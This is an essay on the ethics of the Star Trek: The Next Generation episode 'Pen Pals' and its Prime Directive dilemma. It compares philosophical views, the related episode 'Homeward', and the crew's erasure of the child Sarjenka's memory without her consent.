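Seven chapters of *The Ultimate Star Trek and Philosophy* (2016), edited by Decker and Jason Eberl, deal with the Prime Directive. One of them, "Make It So" by Alejandro Bárcenas and Steve Bein, compares how Kant, Confucius and Aristotle would approach it. None of these traditions clearly supports Worf's position.

Like Worf, Kant believed in duties that hold whatever the consequences, but his argument about helping others seems to count against Worf's position. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he discusses a comfortable man who wishes others no harm but doesn't want to help them. Kant thinks this man cannot will that everyone live by his principle, because he will sometimes need help himself. Starfleet officers need such help in *Star Trek: Voyager*. Women at Warp's hosts recall episodes in which the crew of a stranded ship asks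 more advanced societies for help and is shaken when they refuse because of their own versions of the Prime Directive.

Confucian ethics gives great weight to established rules of conduct, but also to humaneness and particular relationships, so Data's friendship would count for something. Someone asks Mencius, the best-known early follower of Confucius, whether the rule that men and women should not touch hands forbids a man to pull his drowning sister-in-law out of the water. Mencius says that only a beast would leave her there. He doesn't reject the rule, and his answer doesn't depend on whether she called for help.

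Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that even good laws are wrong in some cases because they have to be general. A fair judge corrects the law by asking what the lawmaker would have said about the case at hand. If the Prime Directive's drafters were worried about conquest and cultural damage, they probably would not have wanted it to stop a captain from quietly repairing a planet.

### "Homeward"

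The series returned to the question five years later in "Homeward", which aired on 17 January 1994. The *Enterprise* answers a distress call from Nikolai Rozhenko, Worf's human foster brother, who has been observing a pre-warp people on Boraal II. The planet will lose its atmosphere within 38 hours, and Rozhenko begs Picard to save at least one village. Unlike in "Pen Pals", Picard refuses, and the officers watch from the bridge as the planet becomes uninhabitable.

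Rozhenko, however, has secretly beamed the villagers into a holodeck that imitates their home. "I refuse to be bound by an abstraction," he says, a line that DeCandido's review of "Homeward" quotes as the central point. Picard is furious, but he agrees to take the villagers, the only survivors of Boraal II, to another planet while they believe they are traveling on foot.

Picard's exception for Sarjenka doesn't cover the Boraalans in "Homeward", because none of them has asked for help. The distress call came from a Federation observer, and the villagers have no radio. If the exception depends on a plea, the Dremans lived because one of them had a transmitter. A character in "Homeward" says that Starfleet has let 60 races die out rather than interfere, a figure that Sue, another Women at Warp host, finds terrible.

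A better distinction between the two cases is that Wesley's team could repair Drema IV from orbit, while nobody can restore the atmosphere of Boraal II, so any rescue there means moving people and either deceiving them or telling them the truth. One villager, Vorin, wanders out of the holodeck and discovers where he is. The ship's doctor can't erase his memory, and Vorin kills himself. His death is the best evidence in either episode that contact can do the damage Picard fears. But it only weakly supports Picard's refusal, since Vorin would have died with everyone else if Rozhenko had obeyed.

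Bennett thinks "Pen Pals" handles the issue better than "Homeward" because the crew finally rejects the extreme reading of the Prime Directive, whereas "Homeward" arranges events to make that reading look valid. Jarrah roots for Rozhenko throughout "Homeward". She adds that series writer Ronald D. Moore said in an interview about the episode that the Prime Directive would need to be more flexible than it is.

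## Erasing Sarjenka's memory

Once the planet is stable, Sarjenka, a Dreman child, is still aboard the *Enterprise*. She knows what Data is and has watched the ship save her world. Picard orders Pulaski to erase her memories of Data and the ship. According to Memory Alpha, he does this to limit the violation of the Prime Directive.

In sickbay, Sarjenka picks up an Elanin singer stone from Pulaski's desk. It sings a different song for each person who touches it, but is silent for Data. Pulaski tells Data that remembering him and the ship would complicate the girl's future, and that she "has to be the person she was born to be." Mooney, on The M0vie Blog, treats this as Pulaski's justification for the erasure. According to Green's review, Picard also insists that Sarjenka must live the life she was born to, and Pulaski supports him.

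Data goes along with erasing Sarjenka's memory. He wishes she could remember him, according to Green, and takes her home reluctantly. DeCandido's *Star Trek* review says that Pulaski, just before she performs the procedure, compliments Data on what he did. Data then leaves the sleeping girl in her bed with the stone in her hand.

None of the detailed accounts mentions anyone asking Sarjenka whether she agrees, or arguing for leaving her memory alone. Data's wish comes closest to an objection, but it expresses regret about losing a friend. He had persuaded Picard to let him visit the planet only hours before, so he knew the captain could be swayed, but he apparently doesn't try. In his Mark Watches review, Mark Oshiro found it jarring that "no one seems all that upset" about what the crew does to her.

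The decision to erase Sarjenka's memory is especially odd so soon after "The Measure of a Man". In that episode, Maddox planned to copy Data's memories into a computer before taking him apart, and Data refused partly because he thought something in them would not survive the copying. Data got a hearing, and Picard argued for him. Sarjenka would lose eight weeks of conversations and her visit to the ship, yet Picard orders the erasure without giving her a hearing or an advocate.

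### The case for making her forget

By this point Sarjenka knows about the ship and about other worlds, which the Prime Directive was supposed to prevent. Undoing the repair of the planet would kill everyone on it, so her knowledge is the part of the breach that the crew can still reverse without killing anyone.

According to Green, Pulaski also thinks that the erasure protects Sarjenka. If Sarjenka told her family that she had been to space and that her friend there was a machine, they probably wouldn't believe her. If people did believe her, things might be worse, because she would be the only witness to the most important event in her planet's history. She would either have to keep it to herself or spend her life answering questions about it.

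Later episodes give this worry some support. In "Who Watches the Watchers", broadcast in October 1989, Liko, a man from a people with Bronze Age technology, wakes up in the *Enterprise*'s sickbay and sees Picard giving orders. The ship's next doctor, Beverly Crusher, tries and fails to erase his memory. Liko goes home convinced that Picard is a god, and he is soon ready to kill Troi to please him. Crusher also can't erase the memory of Vorin, the villager who kills himself in "Homeward".

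Sarjenka differs from Liko and Vorin in important ways. Liko had no idea what he was looking at, while Data has explained to Sarjenka what he is. Vorin had just lost his planet and discovered that his surroundings were fake, whereas Sarjenka's planet is safe and she had been hoping for months that somebody was out there. The crew has no particular sign that Data's reply has harmed her. She was frightened when she came aboard, but she had just escaped an earthquake, and she wanted to stay with Data.

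### Deciding for her

Oshiro calls the erasure "a nonconsensual medical procedure, plain and simple," which is the most serious objection to it. Sarjenka is a child, so her agreement alone might not have been enough. Doctors treat some children who object, but they ordinarily need a parent's permission and an illness to treat, and Pulaski has neither.

In *Informed Consent, Parental Permission, and Assent in Pediatric Practice* (1995), the American Academy of Pediatrics advises doctors to seek a child's agreement as far as the child can give it. If they intend to go ahead whatever the child says, they shouldn't pretend to ask, but they should tell her what is going to happen and not deceive her. By that standard, even if Picard was right to order the erasure, someone should have explained it to Sarjenka first.

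The Prime Directive explains why Picard couldn't consult Sarjenka's father or a Dreman government, since he would have had to reveal the ship to them. It doesn't excuse the crew from consulting Sarjenka before erasing her memory. She already knew about the ship, so she was the only Dreman the officers could have spoken to freely without making the breach worse.

The crew also can't presume that Sarjenka would have agreed. The officers could repair the planet without asking because people generally want to live, but it's much less safe to assume that a girl who spent weeks calling for someone to answer would want to forget that someone did. The available evidence suggests she wouldn't, because she refused to leave Data when Troi tried to lead her off the bridge.

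Picard is treated better than Sarjenka when his own memory is erased in "Clues", a 1991 episode in which a reclusive species wants the *Enterprise* crew to forget having met them. He agrees to let them erase everyone's memory because they will otherwise destroy the ship. They can't erase Data's memory, so Picard orders him to keep the secret. Picard has very little choice, but he knows what he is giving up and negotiates the terms.

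Mooney objects to Pulaski's reasoning that Sarjenka has to be the person she was born to be. By that logic, he argues, she should be dead, because her whole people would have died without the *Enterprise*. He adds that memories help make people who they are, so tampering with Sarjenka's comes close to altering her personality. In Mooney's view, the officers end up acting like gods, which Riker had warned them against.

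The objection works against Pulaski's words, but she could have relied on a more modest principle, that a rescuer might keep only as much interference as the rescue requires and undo the rest. Under that principle, Sarjenka keeps her life and her planet but loses her knowledge of the ship, and nobody has to claim that she was born for any particular future. However, the principle counts the erasure as removing interference, and for Sarjenka, having a doctor remove part of her memory is a greater interference than keeping it would be. She had also already built her life around the radio to some extent, since she ran back into an earthquake for it, and she made the first call before anyone from Starfleet had influenced her.

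Oshiro criticizes the convenience of the erasure more harshly than Mooney does. He thinks it is best for the *Enterprise* "and literally no one else," and compares it to cleaning up the legal mess that Data had made. That goes a little too far, since Picard has recorded Sarjenka's message in his log and isn't hiding the contact from Starfleet. But the erasure does leave Starfleet less to complain about, and a captain in that position shouldn't be the only judge of whether it is good for the child. The rescue still leaves Sarjenka without her friend or part of her past, and Data without Sarjenka, while Picard, who made the decision, loses very little.

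In Doux Reviews' *Star Trek The Next Generation* (2015), Juliette Harrisson asks whether anyone else is worried that Starfleet has the technology to wipe people's memories and is ready to use it. Mooney calls it Orwellian and points out that the series had never mentioned it before. In "Pen Pals", the procedure requires only the captain's order and the doctor's agreement. A society that took the procedure seriously would presumably want someone outside the ship to review its use, or at least require the captain to record why he had no alternative.

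### A secret rescue or an open one

Erasing Sarjenka's memory completes a rescue that the Dremans don't know about. Whether this respects their independence depends on what independence means. Pendard, the commenter who defends the Prime Directive under DeCandido's review, denies that an alien society has a right to choose its own future, and thinks the rule guarantees only that it can develop without outside interference. Pendard guesses that nine out of ten Stone Age cultures would accept education and phasers (Starfleet's hand weapons) if someone offered them, but says they have no right to either.

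Bennett values the ability to choose most, and by his standard the secret rescue is rather bad. Erasing Sarjenka's memory prevents the Dremans from even forming an opinion about it afterward.

Secrecy keeps the Dremans from coming to depend on Starfleet or reorganizing their religion around it. But it also leaves them with a false picture of their own world. Their planet was about to shatter like its neighbor when the earthquakes stopped, and Dreman scientists will look for a natural explanation and never find the right one. They won't know that the planet's crust is full of dilithium, which other civilizations want, or what to look for if the earthquakes start again.

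The Dremans may also be better able to cope with the truth than the crew assumes. A commenter on Doux Reviews noticed that Sarjenka's house has doors that vanish at the wave of a hand, which is not primitive technology. In "Who Watches the Watchers", Picard finally restores calm among Liko's people by bringing their leader aboard and telling her the truth. They have far less technology than the Dremans, and he leaves them with their memories.

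Repairing the planet in secret was reasonable in an emergency, but the emergency had ended by the time Picard ordered the erasure. He could have considered telling the Dremans something, but he doesn't in any account of the episode. An open rescue would have respected their independence better if they could cope with the news, which is uncertain. Given that uncertainty, Picard had a decent case for keeping the ship secret from the rest of the planet, but a weaker one for erasing the memory of Sarjenka, the one Dreman who already knew about it.

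### The singing stone

Sarjenka will wake up holding a stone she doesn't recognize. Adam Pranica, a host of the podcast *The Greatest Generation*, argued in 2016 that it makes no sense for Data to leave it with her, because he knows she won't remember him or the stone. Pranica concluded that Data must be doing it for himself, and asked, "if he doesn't have feelings, why is he doing it?"

The stone Data leaves with Sarjenka can be a gift to her even if she never knows where it came from. People give anonymously, and they leave things for babies who won't remember them. Data saw that she liked the stone, and it will still sing for her after she has forgotten sickbay. By some accounts Pulaski had already given it to her, in which case Data is only making sure she keeps it. He doesn't need emotions to do this, just as he didn't need them to want her safe.

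That doesn't quite explain why he chose a souvenir of the ship over, say, a Dreman toy. Sentiment probably played a part, at least in the sense that Data values objects for their associations. When he packs to leave the *Enterprise* in the earlier episode "The Measure of a Man", he takes his medals, a book from Picard and a small hologram of Tasha Yar, a dead crewmate. At the hearing he can't say why he wanted the medals, but he calls the book a reminder of friendship and service. Picard uses these belongings to suggest that Data is more than a machine. They don't prove that Data feels anything, but he plainly keeps things that are no practical use to him, and it would be in character for him to want Sarjenka to have a keepsake too.

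The stone Data gives Sarjenka is an odd keepsake. It sings when she holds it and is silent when he does, but of the two, only he will know why she has it.

Leaving the singing stone with Sarjenka is also another small breach of the Prime Directive. The erasure was meant to remove evidence of the *Enterprise* from Drema IV, and Data puts some back. In the original series episode "A Piece of the Action" (1968), a whole society has modeled itself on a single book about Chicago gangsters that an earlier ship left behind. A singing stone conveys far less than a book, and Sarjenka's family may take it for a toy. Still, nothing else on Drema IV behaves like it, and a curious Dreman could cut it open.

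None of the accounts mentions Data asking permission to leave the stone with Sarjenka. As when he first answered her, he did something small and kind that he should have cleared with Picard. He may even have meant the stone as a mild protest against the erasure, though he says nothing to suggest it. Most likely, he wanted her to have something she had enjoyed and to keep some trace of their friendship.

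### "I had to help"

Data goes to Picard's ready room, the captain's office beside the bridge, to apologize for putting him in a difficult position. Picard won't accept the apology. He is grateful for the reminder that some obligations go beyond duty. Mooney quotes his explanation: "One of my officers, one of my friends, was troubled. I had to help."

Picard's log says he acted because Sarjenka had called for help, but here he says he acted because Data was troubled. It's a generous thing to tell a subordinate, and it reminds Mooney of Kirk, who says in "The City on the Edge of Forever" (1967) that "let me help" are three of the most important words there are. But it is an alarming reason for saving a planet, because the Dremans would have been in just as much danger if Data had been less attached to Sarjenka.

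Picard rewards Data's concern for somebody outside the ship and his willingness to bring it to the captain, and both deserve it. But he overlooks the eight weeks of secrecy and the decision to bring Sarjenka aboard, and no account mentions a reprimand. Picard had broken the Prime Directive himself by then, so disciplining Data for breaking it first would have been awkward. He could still have thanked Data for caring about Sarjenka and told him to report such a contact on the first day next time. Without that, Data might reasonably conclude that breaking the rule is fine if the captain eventually agrees.

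Picard handles a similar conversation better in the second part of "Redemption" (1991). Data, temporarily in command of another ship, has disobeyed Picard's order so that he could expose a hidden enemy fleet, and he offers to accept punishment. Picard tells him that Starfleet doesn't want officers who follow orders blindly. He also judges the disobedience itself, which he doesn't do in "Pen Pals", by saying that Data's actions were appropriate in the circumstances.

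Sarjenka won't remember Data, but he tells Picard he is content that he will remember her. Picard replies that "remembrance and regrets" are also part of friendship, and that Data is a step closer to understanding humanity. Oshiro finds this gross because it turns what the crew did to Sarjenka into a lesson for Data. He unfairly describes Picard as saying that her continued trauma will help Data learn, when Picard is talking about Data's regret. Still, nobody apologizes to Sarjenka, although Data apologizes to the captain for the inconvenience.

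### Sarjenka in the novels

Sarjenka never reappeared in *The Next Generation*, but she is a regular character in the licensed book series *Starfleet Corps of Engineers*, according to the *Star Trek* review by DeCandido, who also wrote for the series. In a flashback in Terri Osborne's story "Progress", Pulaski returns to Drema IV four years after the episode. By then a group called the Exiles has invaded the planet, and the Dremans have made contact with the Federation. A reader commenting on the review adds that the Federation had to reveal itself because it badly needed the dilithium and the Dremans needed protection. Sarjenka enters Starfleet Academy to become a doctor and later serves as assistant chief medical officer of the ship *da Vinci*.

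In Osborne's "Remembrance of Things Past", a crossover with *The Next Generation*, Sarjenka recovers her memories and confronts Picard, which gives her a chance to object that she never gets on screen. The story is outside the television continuity, so it can't establish whether the erasure in "Pen Pals" was permanent or whether secrecy harmed the Dremans.
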